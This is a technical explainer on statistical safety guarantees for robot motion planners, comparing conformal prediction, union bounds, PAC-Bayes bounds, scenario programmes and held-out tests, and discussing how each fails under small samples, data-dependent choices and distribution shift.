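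The calibration set is also too small for the stated target. The researchers set δ at 1 per cent for trips of about 80 steps, and their formula divides δ by 80. A finite radius then requires at least 7,999 calibration recordings, but they had 1,000, so the formula gives an infinite radius. Dividing δ by the seven steps of the lookahead instead would require only 699, but the guarantee would then cover a single seven-step prediction rather than the whole trip. The 10 collisions in 1,000 trials match the 1 per cent target, although the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

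*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates twice to get a guarantee for the complete system. First, conformal prediction puts a lower bound on a learned estimate of how safe the next state would be. If the bound falls to zero or below, the system switches from its normal controller to a learned safety policy. This policy has no safety guarantee of its own, so the second calibration uses complete trajectories from runs of the whole switching system. As with a certificate from test trips, the result covers only the system tested.

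### Waiting for a gap

Many planners still use one radius per step. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), for a robot that balances on a ball, enlarges each obstacle by that radius and can work with a predictor as simple as one that assumes straight-line motion at constant speed. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the planner choose how much confidence to require at each place and time.

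Their global planner divides the floor into cells and groups the times at which each cell is safe into intervals. A cell in the aisle might be safe at 95 per cent confidence from second 0 to 4 and again from second 9 to 15. The search needs one entry per interval instead of one per second, and it can find a plan where the robot waits at the side and crosses after second 9. A second planner, for open spaces, grows a tree of random positions with arrival times. It requires high confidence for the near future and less for later steps, because a fixed high level could make the later circles so large that no route remains. The robot follows only the first segment before it plans again. This planner also adjusts its margins during the trip by adaptive conformal prediction, which controls the long-run average of misses.

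The guarantee for a whole trajectory is again a union bound. If every step has 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the risk of a 20-step trip is 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The formula for confidence also divides the number of calibration errors smaller than the robot's distance from the nearest predicted obstacle by n, although the rank argument requires n + 1. With 99 recordings, a cell beyond the largest error gets a confidence of 100 per cent, and a 20-step path through such cells gets a calculated risk of zero. The rank argument supports only 99 per cent confidence per step, which gives a total risk of up to 20 per cent.

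Another difficulty is that the planner selects its confidence levels after seeing the predictions, whereas conformal prediction guarantees coverage for a level fixed in advance. If the planner accepts lower levels mostly in crowds, and the predictions are worst there, the true risk may be higher than the calculated risk. The experiments do not show whether this happens, because the paper gives no collision rate over repeated trials. It presents only snapshots of individual runs, including one in which a baseline planner without the conformal margins collides.

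### A robot that cannot move

Large circles can block every route, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Suppose the aisle is 3 metres wide, the robot's centre must stay 0.4 metres from the wall, and a person stands in the middle. The robot's centre can then pass at most 1.1 metres from the predicted position. With a required distance of 0.5 metres, any radius above 0.6 metres blocks the aisle, and the robot can only wait for the person to leave.

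A shortage of data alone can cause this. With 1,998 calibration trips and the union bound, the radius is infinite and the robot cannot enter the aisle. One more trip makes the radius finite, but equal to the largest error recorded at that step. If the camera once lost track of a person and the recorded error was 8 metres, the robot must stay 8 metres away from everyone. The engineers need another 2,000 trips before they can ignore that error, or 100 if they use one score per trip.

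Planners that lower the confidence level until they find a route, or that turn the constraint into a penalty, weaken the guarantee. Kim and Kim point out that such planners no longer respect the set that the calibration produced. If the warehouse robot switches from 99 to 90 per cent confidence whenever the aisle is full, it takes its largest risks when it could hit the most people.

Planners often add their own safety buffer around obstacles on top of the conformal margin, which closes passages that the margin alone would leave open. Kim and Kim's planner removes this buffer and instead requires that the vehicle can always brake before it reaches the margin, allowing for the measured error in following its path. The planner checks this both when it plans and at every command. In simulated flights through a foggy tunnel, the vehicle entered the forbidden zone much less often than with the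 usual design and reached somewhat more goals.

Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, address the problem that a robot's valid plan can become invalid during a trip. The predictor issues new circles as the robot moves, and one of them may cover its chosen route. They calibrate the predictions made at every time step for every later step together, using one score that divides each error by the largest training error for the same pair of steps. A 20-step trip has 210 such pairs. For a 1 per cent failure rate, a union bound over them would need 20,999 calibration trips, while the single score needs only 99.

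On at least 99 per cent of trips, a person's position at a given step then lies inside every circle drawn for that step, so the robot is safe if it stays outside at least one of them. An old plan therefore remains permitted even if a newer circle covers it, and if the optimisation problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later decision. This removes the most awkward assumption of the 2023 theorem without lowering the confidence level. But the robot must still start with a plan for the whole trip, including the end, when the predictions are least accurate and the circles largest. In the CARLA test, no such plan existed with the wider circles of the union bound.

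## PAC bounds, and which question each bound answers

Engineers usually try several versions of a planner, with different margins, predictors and fallback rules. They run each version on a set of trips and keep the one with the best record. If they then use that record to certify the planner, they overstate its safety, because the best record can be partly due to luck.

### Choosing among candidates

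If 50 planners each collide on just over 1 per cent of trips, and each makes its own 299 trips, the probability that at least one of them has no collisions is 92 per cent.

The simplest remedy is a held-out test set. The engineers choose the winner in any way they like, then test it on 299 fresh trips. The number of candidates and how they were trained no longer matter. But the test set works only once. If the winner fails and the engineers test the runner-up on the same trips, those trips have become part of the selection.

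The other remedy is to use all the data for both purposes and divide β among the candidates by the union bound. Each of the 50 planners then has an error allowance of 0.1 per cent and needs 688 clean trips instead of 299. This requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so with a million candidates each would need 1,673. All of them can run on the same recorded trips in a simulator, because the union bound does not require their failures to be independent.

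In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) bound a robot's failure probability and average cost from simulated runs. They correct the bounds when they use the same runs to choose the best of several policies. They use a simulated robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom to show that the correction is necessary.

The two remedies also differ in how likely a good planner is to pass. A planner with a true collision rate of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 fresh trips without a collision, but only a 50 per cent chance of completing 688 trips without one.

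The engineers can divide β unequally. If they expect one planner to do best, they can give it half of β and split the rest equally among the other 49. That planner then needs 368 clean trips, and each of the others needs 755. The engineers must set these shares before they see any data, since otherwise they could give the largest share to whichever planner happened to do well.

### Bounds for learned controllers

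A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so dividing β among them one by one does not work. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, spreads the allowance as a probability distribution instead. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robot controllers. The engineers proceed in three steps:

1. Before seeing any data, they choose a distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior.
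2. They collect N environments, such as N arrangements of obstacles, and work out how each policy performs in each one.
3. They choose a second distribution P over policies, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way.

With confidence at least 1 − β, the failure rate in new environments then satisfies

R(P) ≤ r(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N) ).

Here r(P) is the average failure rate of policies drawn from P in the N recorded environments, and R(P) is their average failure rate in new environments. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite list of policies, it is the sum of P(j) · ln(P(j)/P₀(j)) over all policies. If the prior treats 50 planners equally and the posterior picks one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. If the posterior spreads its weight evenly over ten planners, it is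 ln 5, or about 1.6. A choice that depends less on the data therefore gets a tighter bound.

The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so engineers can search for the posterior that minimizes the right-hand side. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that roboticists increasingly use such bounds both to certify policies and as training objectives.

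The premises are:

- The recorded environments and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Nobody needs to know what that distribution is.
- The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. Counting a collision as 1 and a safe run as 0 satisfies this.
- The engineers can find the cost of any policy in every recorded environment, usually with a simulator.
- The prior does not depend on the recorded environments. It need not be accurate, but a poor prior gives a loose bound.

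Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle that drives for five seconds at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. The vehicle measures distances along 20 rays and turns away from nearby obstacles. They wrote 50 versions of the steering rule, gave them equal prior weight and optimised the posterior at 99 per cent confidence. They estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 new environments.

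| Training environments | Bound on the collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the bound, since the vehicle itself hardly gets safer. A hundred environments are too few to certify a low collision rate. Even with no training collisions and a posterior equal to the prior, the tighter version of the formula that Majumdar and colleagues use for their reported bounds gives a bound of 7.3 per cent.

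A more flexible steering rule with ten adjustable numbers collided less often, in about 7.5 per cent of new environments, but its bound from 100 environments was 22.4 per cent. The researchers also trained a neural network to grasp objects, using 2,000 training objects to guarantee a success rate of at least 70.6 per cent. The network succeeded on 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the divergence penalty succeeded on about 78 per cent and had no guarantee.

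They also flew a small drone among real obstacles, using steering rules from 1,000 simulated environments with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That is consistent with the guarantee, but the Clopper-Pearson interval for the real success rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent, so it also includes rates below the guarantee.

If the warehouse robot's engineers put all the weight on one of 50 planners, the tighter version of the PAC-Bayes bound requires 1,105 clean trips, compared with 688 for the union bound. But the PAC-Bayes bound still works for neural networks, where the union bound would have to cover infinitely many candidates.

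The bound also covers an average over policies. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), which applies PAC-Bayes to robots that learn from human demonstrations, states its guarantee for policies drawn at random from the posterior. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to ten planners, of which nine never collide and one collides on 10 per cent of trips. The average collision rate is the permitted 1 per cent. A robot that draws a new planner for every trip has a 1 per cent risk on each trip. But if the engineers draw one planner for each warehouse and keep it, one warehouse in ten has a robot that collides ten times as often as the operator allows. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical applications may need a single fixed policy and leave that case to future work.

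A better prior tightens the bound with the same real data. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) get their prior from a generative model that produces synthetic environments, then update it with real ones. The guarantee holds even if the generative model is inaccurate, because it depends only on the real environments. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) combines a PAC-Bayes bound over environments with a worst-case guarantee over disturbances, so the certificate holds in a new environment for any disturbance in a given set.

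### Where the methods coincide

Each method fixes some things in advance and determines the rest from the data. The table gives the number of trips or stops needed for a rate of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, assuming no failures and no discarded samples.

| Method | Fixed beforehand | Chosen with the data | Rate that the bound covers | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | One policy | Nothing | Failures of that policy | 299 |
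| Union bound | A list of 50 policies | One policy from the list | Failures of the chosen policy | 688 |
| PAC-Bayes | A prior, here equal weights on 50 policies | A posterior, here all weight on one | Average failures of policies drawn from the posterior | 1,105 |
| Scenario programme | The form of the design, here one variable | The value of the variable | New cases that break the design | 299 |
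| Conformal prediction | The predictor and the rank of the score to use, here the largest | The radius | New scores above the radius | 299 |

The number 299 appears three times because all three methods go wrong only if every sample avoids the worst 1 per cent of cases. In the held-out test, a policy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time then passes because no trip fails. In the other two, the longest stop or the largest score is then too small. The probability that 299 independent samples all avoid the worst 1 per cent is 0.99 to the power 299, or 4.95 per cent. With 298 samples it is 5.004 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit.

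O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that the connection holds beyond this case. They treat the choice of a conformal radius as a scenario programme with one variable. The programme finds the smallest number that is at least as large as every score, after the engineers discard the r largest of m scores. If the scores are independent and no two are equal, the probability that the radius misses more than a fraction ε of new cases is exactly

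Σ C(m, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(m − i), with i running from 0 to r.

The same sum gives the error of a test that tolerates r failures in m trials. The average miss rate is (r + 1)/(m + 1), which is the marginal guarantee of conformal prediction. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues uses a looser formula in place of the sum. For a 1 per cent miss rate at 95 per cent confidence, that formula gives no finite radius with fewer than about 15,000 scores.

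O'Sullivan and colleagues also derive a result about scenario programmes from the conformal rank argument. If a programme has d variables and exactly d samples determine its solution, the average violation probability is d/(m + 1). This formula gives the 0.64 per cent average for the clearance rule with ten variables.

The scenario bound can also remove the need for a separate calibration set. In *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025) fit a prediction region by solving a linear programme and certify it with the same data. Their regions are zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat sides that can capture how errors in several outputs vary together.

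### When two methods give the same set

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare held-out tests, scenario programmes and conformal prediction on the task of estimating the set of states a system can reach at a given time. Their example is the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system that can behave chaotically. They fit an ellipse to 1,500 sampled end states, then use new samples to test it or adjust its size.

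They also give conditions under which conformal prediction and a scenario programme produce the same set. Both methods must start from the same shape, adjust only its size, use the same number of samples S, the same ε and the same β, and discard the same number of samples, k. This leads to two equations for S and ε, and the researchers report that solving them together is numerically unstable.

The equations imply that k = ε(S + 1) − 1 and that ε is about 1/(2S · ln(1/β)). For any confidence above about 39 per cent, k is then negative, which is impossible because k is the number of discarded samples. The conditions set the average miss rate of the conformal set equal to ε, but with many samples, about half of all calibration sets then give a miss rate above ε. A scenario programme has to keep its miss rate below ε with high confidence. The two methods agree if the engineers aim for a lower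 average miss rate, as the formula of O'Sullivan and colleagues allows. With 299 scores and the largest as the radius, for example, the average miss rate is only 1 in 300.

Dietrich and colleagues show that the conformal and scenario sets become similar with enough data. They set both the conformal miss rate and the scenario ε to 5 per cent. With 72,347 samples, the scenario programme discards 3,231, the conformal rule implies discarding 3,616, and the two sets were nearly identical. With 1,047 samples, the scenario programme discards 6 and the conformal rule implies discarding 51. The conformal method then shrank the original ellipse by a volume of 3.2, compared with 0.2 for the scenario programme, but its smaller set has a weaker guarantee. They chose 1,047 samples to keep conformal coverage within 5 percentage points of 95 per cent, which allows a miss rate of up to 10 per cent.

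### The two-trip example

The proof by O'Sullivan and colleagues assumes that no two scores are equal. Scoring each trip as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise violates this assumption, and the most serious dispute about conformal safety certificates concerns such scores. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that conformal prediction does not estimate a failure rate, and that published certificates for robots treat it as if it does.

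In the example, the method uses two recorded trips to predict a set of possible results for a third. For each possible result, it calculates what share of the three trips' scores, including that result's own, are at least as high as that result's score. It keeps the result if this share exceeds a chosen level s. A safe result always has a share of 1, so it stays in the set. With s = 2/3 and a true collision rate of p, the possibilities are as follows.

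| Recorded collisions | Probability | Share for "collision" | Predicted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − p)² | 1/3 | Safe |
| 1 | 2p(1 − p) | 2/3 | Safe |
| 2 | p² | 1 | Safe or collision |

A theorem that Vovk proved in 2012 describes how reliable these sets are. For any ε fixed in advance, the predicted set contains the third result with probability at least 1 − ε, and this holds for at least a fraction ε² of all possible pairs of recorded trips. With ε = 0.9, at least 81 per cent of pairs lead to a set that is right at least 10 per cent of the time. (The numbers are absurd for a safety claim because two trips show so little.)

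Now suppose the engineers record one collision, so the predicted set is "safe". It is tempting to conclude with 81 per cent confidence that the collision rate is at most 90 per cent. Coppola and Mazo check what the theorem supports in each case:

- If p is at most 0.9, a third trip is safe at least 10 per cent of the time. Every predicted set includes "safe", so every set is good enough.
- If p is above 0.9, the set "safe" is not good enough. Only the set that includes both results is, and it appears when both recorded trips end in a collision. This happens with probability p², which is more than 0.81.

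The theorem therefore holds in both cases, but in the second only because the method often predicts that anything may happen. We can't turn a statement about how often the set is right into one about p. Coppola and Mazo confirmed this by simulation for 99 values of ε. When the true rate was slightly above ε, the only sets that reached the required coverage were those that excluded nothing.

Coppola and Mazo apply the criticism to Vincent and colleagues, to Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), and to a later paper that builds on its method. Lin and Bansal wanted to know the probability that a randomly sampled starting state leads to a safe trajectory. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial intervals, such as Clopper-Pearson, for such questions.

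### A rule that survives the objection

The objection is correct about what the theorem states, but the same calculation can still yield a valid certificate. Suppose the engineers fix s and ε before the trips and adopt a rule. If the predicted set excludes a collision, they report that the failure rate is at most ε. Otherwise they report nothing. The rule can mislead them only by producing a false report, and there are again two cases:

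- If p is at most ε, the report is true whenever they make it.
- If p is above ε, the report is false, and they make it after zero or one recorded collision. This happens with probability 1 − p², which is less than 1 − ε².

With ε = 0.9, the engineers make a false report at most 19 per cent of the time, whatever the true rate, which is what 81 per cent confidence means. If the true rate is 95 per cent, for example, they make a false report 9.75 per cent of the time and otherwise make no report.

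Coppola and Mazo point out that in this case the interval from 0 to 90 per cent can never contain the true rate. But once the data are in, any confidence interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. A robot that collides on 2 per cent of trips has a 0.24 per cent chance of completing 299 trips without a collision, and if it does, the certificate that its collision rate is at most 1 per cent is false. The confidence level describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular certificate is true.

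With 299 trips and s = 1/300, the rule's predicted set excludes a collision only if every trip was safe, so the rule is the zero-failure test. In general, the engineers report a rate of at most ε exactly when the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is at most ε. Vincent and colleagues claimed that their conformal bound reduces to Clopper-Pearson for pass-or-fail data, and Coppola and Mazo say they have disproved this. The claim holds for the rule with fixed levels, but not for Vovk's theorem by itself, where the uninformative sets also count as successes.

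The conformal version has no advantage here. After two collisions in 299 trips, the rule gives no result, while the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound of about 2.1 per cent.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

The rule depends on fixing the levels in advance. Coppola and Mazo, O'Sullivan and colleagues, and Dietrich and colleagues criticise Lin and Bansal for setting a level from the number of violations they observed.

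Suppose the engineers start with a clearance of 2 metres for the robot, record some emergency stops and find that k of them were longer. They then discard those k stops, shorten the clearance to the longest remaining stop, and claim for it the upper bound that a test with k failures would give. But that bound was for the 2-metre clearance, and the robot overruns the shorter one more often.

Two stops are enough to check the error. Let β be 19 per cent, so that the test bound is 56.4 per cent with no failures and 90 per cent with one. Suppose that half of all stops are longer than 2 metres. The claim is false in two situations:

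- Neither stop is longer than 2 metres, and both are among the shortest 43.6 per cent of all stops. The probability is 0.436², or 19 per cent.
- One stop is longer than 2 metres, and the other is among the shortest 10 per cent. The probability is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 10 per cent.

The engineers therefore make a false claim 29 per cent of the time instead of the stated 19. The problem persists with more data. If 0.9 per cent of all stops are longer than 2 metres, and the engineers use 299 stops at a nominal 95 per cent confidence, their claim is false about 8.2 per cent of the time instead of 5.

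Dietrich and colleagues correct this with another union bound. The number of violations among K samples can be any of K + 1 values, from 0 to K. They apply the conformal guarantee to each value with an error allowance of β/(K + 1), so all the guarantees hold together with confidence 1 − β, including the one for the number of violations the engineers observe.

With 299 stops within the clearance, the correction loosens the bound from 1 to 2.9 per cent, and the engineers would need 984 such stops to bring it back to 1 per cent. On the Duffing oscillator, Dietrich and colleagues compared the corrected conformal bound with a held-out test of the original ellipse, averaging over 50 repetitions.

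| New samples | Held-out test | Conformal prediction with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

A held-out test needs no correction because the safety region stays the same whatever the failure count. More failures give a higher bound, so for any true failure rate the bound is too low only when the count is at or below some cut-off, which happens with probability at most β. This also limits the practical consequences of the dispute. If the region was fixed before anyone drew the test samples, the Clopper-Pearson bound for the observed count is valid, even if the published argument for the same number relies on the wrong theorem. If the engineers used the count to move the region, they need the correction or new data.

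Dietrich and colleagues recommend a held-out test for a set that already exists, and a scenario programme when the same data must both shape and certify the set. They see conformal prediction mainly as a way to repair a poor set. For the robot's clearance, using new data takes 299 fresh stops, about 30 per cent as many as the corrected bound would require.

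## When deployment differs from the sample

Collision counts, scenario programmes, conformal margins and PAC-Bayes bounds all assume that deployment cases come from the distribution the engineers sampled. Even a "distribution-free" bound needs this assumption. Its guarantee applies to any distribution P, but only when the data and the future trips both come from P.

Suppose the robot completes 299 clean test trips in an aisle without hand trucks. If every later trip meets a hand truck whose low frame the sensors miss, the robot may collide on all of them even though the certificate for P is still true.

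### Adding the size of the shift

The simplest repair is to put a number on the difference. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. A collision is one such event. If the distance between the sampled and the new distribution is at most η, the collision rate rises by at most η, and the bound on the violation probability becomes

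ε + η.

The confidence stays at 1 − β, since it concerns only the original sample. With η = 0.05, a certified rate of 1 per cent becomes 6 per cent.

The collision rate can come close to the bound. If 5 per cent of the trips are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the distance is at most 0.05. If the robot also collides on every new trip, the overall rate can reach 0.95 × 1 + 5 = 5.95 per cent.

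Engineers can also use the formula in reverse. To stay within 1 per cent despite a shift of 0.5 per cent, they have to certify 0.5 per cent on the original distribution, which takes 598 clean trips instead of 299. If η is 1 per cent or more, no number of trips is enough. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same correction for conformal prediction, using a lemma from Barber and colleagues (2023). To keep a miss rate of γ after a shift of η, it calibrates for a miss rate of γ − η. With the same figures and one score per trip, the robot needs at least 199 calibration trips to get a finite radius, instead of 99.

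The distance between the sample and deployment distributions must be measured over the same unit as the certificate. If the outcome distribution of each decision shifts by at most 0.25 per cent, the distribution of whole 20-decision trips can shift by almost 5 per cent.

Engineers seldom know η. Before deployment they have no data from the new distribution, and once they have some, a direct test takes fewer trips than bounding η. For example, they could bound the share of new trips with a hand truck at 0.5 per cent by observing 598 trips in the new conditions without one. But 299 clean trips in those conditions would certify the 1 per cent without η. Counting also works only for changes that somebody recognises, and a new floor polish that lengthens every stop may not appear in any log.

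The distance can also be large when nothing important has changed. If people follow a painted line to within a few millimetres and someone repaints it a centimetre to the left, the distance between the old and new distributions of their positions is close to 1, although the robot is no more likely to hit anyone. Some control methods guard against every distribution within some distance of the sampled one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to these methods in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, which is that they require exact knowledge of that set of distributions.

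### Failures that fall on one group

A certificate can be correct even if the robot fails every time in some circumstances. If 1 per cent of trips take place at night, a robot that never collides by day and always collides at night has an overall collision rate of exactly 1 per cent. At 200 trips a day, that is two collisions every night. If the warehouse changes its schedule so that half of all trips take place at night, the rate rises to 50 per cent. The total variation distance between the two schedules is 0.49, so ε + η = 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50, which equals the new rate.

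Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each trip given its exact circumstances, but Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) showed that no distribution-free method can promise this and still give useful predictions. This is because some circumstances, such as the exact weight of the load, never repeat. People might behave unusually, running to the far end of the warehouse, when the load is within a tiny range around one particular weight. If the range is narrow enough, 1,000 calibration trips will almost certainly miss it, so the data look the same whether or not the anomaly exists. A method that is valid for every distribution has to allow for this anomaly and every other one, so for a trip with that weight, its prediction region must include any given spot in the warehouse with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

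A more modest aim is to protect every group above a certain size, without naming the groups. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.01 per cent, then any group that makes up at least 1 per cent of trips has a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, even if all the failures fall in that group. Certifying that overall rate takes 29,956 trips without a failure.

If the engineers name the groups in advance, they can test each one separately. At 95 per cent confidence for each group, 299 clean night trips certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent at night, and 299 clean day trips certify the same limit for the day. The limit still holds overall if the mix of day and night trips changes, because any weighted average of two rates of at most 1 per cent is also at most 1 per cent. The number of trips needed grows with the number of groups. Splitting trips by day or night, wet or dry floor and three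 classes of load gives 12 groups, and certifying all of them together at 95 per cent confidence takes 546 clean trips in each, or 6,552 in total.

Conditions can still shift within a group. Wang, Feng and colleagues handle this for a car among pedestrians by dividing possible situations into small regions and calibrating a margin for each. A new policy may visit the situations in a region in different proportions, so they assume that the distribution of the prediction error changes gradually between situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between their error distributions is at most L · d, for some constant L. Within a region of width Δ, the shift is at most L · Δ. With L = 0.1 per metre and regions 0.2 metres wide, the shift is at most 2 per cent, so a target of 95 per cent coverage requires the 97 per cent quantile of the errors in that region.

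This replaces η with L, which the engineers must estimate too. The number of regions is also a problem. Four coordinates describe the positions of one robot and one person on a floor. If each coordinate ranges over 5 metres, dividing the space into regions with sides of 0.1 metres (0.2 metres between opposite corners) gives 6.25 million regions. Each needs at least 33 recordings before its margin is finite.

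### A policy that changes how people move

A robot can also cause distribution shift. The conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that people ignore the robot. If they react to it, every change to the robot's policy changes the data it encounters.

Suppose the engineers record people while the robot adds a margin of 2 metres to its required distance. On 99 per cent of trips, the worst prediction error is at most 0.35 metres, so they cut the margin to 0.35. The robot now passes closer, people step aside more often, and the error bound for 99 per cent of trips rises to 0.515 metres. The engineers calibrated the margin correctly for the old policy, but it is now too small and the robot drives too close to people. If they recalibrate to 0.515, the robot keeps farther away and the error changes again. In this example the required margin is 0.55 − 0.1r metres when the robot uses a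 margin of r, so repeated calibration settles at 0.5. But the engineers don't know this formula, so they can't calculate that value in advance.

Recalibration may also never settle on a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in the 2026 paper that can be pictured as a vehicle with its controls wired backwards. The model predicts that a positive command moves the vehicle away from a wall, but it actually moves it towards the wall. In the calibration runs, the vehicle receives only negative commands, so it always drives away safely. The engineers use these runs to measure the model's error and set a margin r. They then add a safety filter that keeps the predicted speed away from the wall at r or more when the vehicle reaches it. The filter does this by issuing a positive command of at least r, which drives the vehicle through the wall. The model's error there is at least 2r,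 twice the margin. A larger margin makes the filter issue a larger command, which increases the error further.

### Updating the policy and the margin together

A year earlier, the same researchers had addressed the problem for robots among people in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025). They update the policy in rounds and enlarge each new margin by the most that the update could add to the prediction errors. To do this, they use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which was developed for data that an attacker may alter within known limits, and treat the policy update as the source of the change instead of an attacker.

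The method has these premises:

- The engineers know limits, called Lipschitz constants, on how much a person's next position can change when the robot's position or command changes, or when the person's own position does.
- People's intentions follow the same distribution in every round, and the runs within a round are independent.
- The starting margin is large enough for the first policy to be safe.
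- The robot commits to a full sequence of commands before each trip and does not react along the way.
- The planner finds a solution in every round.

Each round then has five steps:

1. Plan a trip with the current margin r and carry it out n times.
2. Score each run by its largest prediction error, and find the quantile q that covers the required share of runs, with a small allowance for the limited sample.
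3. Compute K, the most that people's paths can move for each unit of change in the robot's commands.
4. Choose a new margin r′ that is at least q plus K times the change in the plan.
5. Plan again with r′.

Step 4 is circular, because the new plan depends on the new margin. A program can search for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition. Alternatively, the engineers can assume that the plan changes by at most a fixed amount per metre of margin. Multiplying that amount by K gives a single number κ, the most that the required margin can change for each metre of change in the margin in use. If κ is below 1, the answer is

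r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) when q ≤ r, and r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) when q > r.

In the example above, the engineers might assume κ = 0.25, although the true effect is 0.1. Starting from 2 metres, the margin falls to 0.68, then 0.52, then 0.50 metres. People's behaviour in those rounds requires margins of 0.48, 0.498 and 0.4997 metres, so the robot is never too close. The researchers prove that, apart from an error due to limited calibration data, the margin converges in this way if κ is below one third and a fixed point exists.

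The guarantee is PAC and applies to each round separately. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the runs in one round, the next policy keeps its distance on at least a fraction 1 − α of trips. Under the union bound, the δs add up across rounds, so after 20 rounds at δ = 5 per cent the bound gives no assurance that every policy was safe. An operator who wants 95 per cent confidence for all 20 has to use δ = 0.25 per cent in each.

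The method also needs many runs. The allowance in step 2 is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which for 1,000 runs and δ = 5 per cent is 3.9 percentage points. This is workable with the 10 per cent target used in the experiments. For the warehouse operator's 1 per cent target, the allowance exceeds the target until n reaches about 15,000, or 75 days of trips for each update. The exact binomial calculation would reduce this to 299 runs, with q set to the largest error.

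The constant K is harder to obtain. Suppose the robot makes a decision every half second, and moving it by a metre shifts a person's next position by at most 2 centimetres. Over 20 decisions, K is 4 if a person's own deviations persist without growing, so changing the robot's speed by 0.1 metres per second adds 0.4 metres to the margin. If deviations can grow by 10 per cent per decision, K is 11.5.

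The worst case can be far too pessimistic to use. In the paper's first simulation, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, and the formula for K gives about 190 even when only distances of at least 0.8 count. The car's speed can reach 5 in each direction, but a change of just 0.01 would add 1.9 to the margin, more than twice the margin the experiment settled on. The researchers allow engineers to estimate K from data instead, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate.

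In that simulation, the predictor does not model the pedestrian's reaction to the car. Over repeated rounds of 1,000 runs, the robust method reduced the margin to about 0.78 and kept the pedestrian within it at the target rate of 90 per cent. Recalibration without the extra term covered almost no paths in the early rounds, and its coverage recovered only once the margin had stabilised. Two methods that calibrated once kept a margin of about 0.54 and had coverage near zero.

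The second simulation, with one drone among five others, is weaker evidence for safety because all four methods avoided every collision. The researchers attribute this to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions themselves. The margin did shrink from 8 metres to about 1, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. The researchers also calibrated a margin for each of the five drones and used the largest, which covers each drone separately at 90 per cent. By the union bound, that guarantees only 50 per cent for all five at once, although measured coverage was above 90. Calibrating on one score per run, the worst error over all the drones, would have guaranteed 90 per cent for all five at once.

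Even with a correct K, the method covers only people's reactions to the robot's plan. If people get used to the robot over several months and stop giving way, their behaviour changes while the plan stays the same, and the margin does not account for this.

### Reweighting old trips

If the engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can reuse old data by weighting each case by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the calibration data. For example, if the share of night trips rises from 1 to 50 per cent, each recorded night trip gets a weight of 50 and each day trip about 0.5. Weighted conformal prediction then finds the margin from the weighted scores and keeps marginal coverage, provided the weights are right and the distribution of errors on each kind of trip has not changed.

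Large weights reduce the effective sample size. Among 1,000 calibration trips, the ten that take place at night now carry half the total weight, so for estimating an average the whole set is worth only about 40 equally weighted trips. The calculation also gives a new night trip a score of infinity with a weight of 50. That is nearly 5 per cent of the total, so at a miss rate of 1 per cent the margin at night is infinite. If the old data contain no night trips, reweighting cannot make up for their absence. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add in the 2026 paper that engineers usually have to estimate the weights, which can lower the actual coverage.

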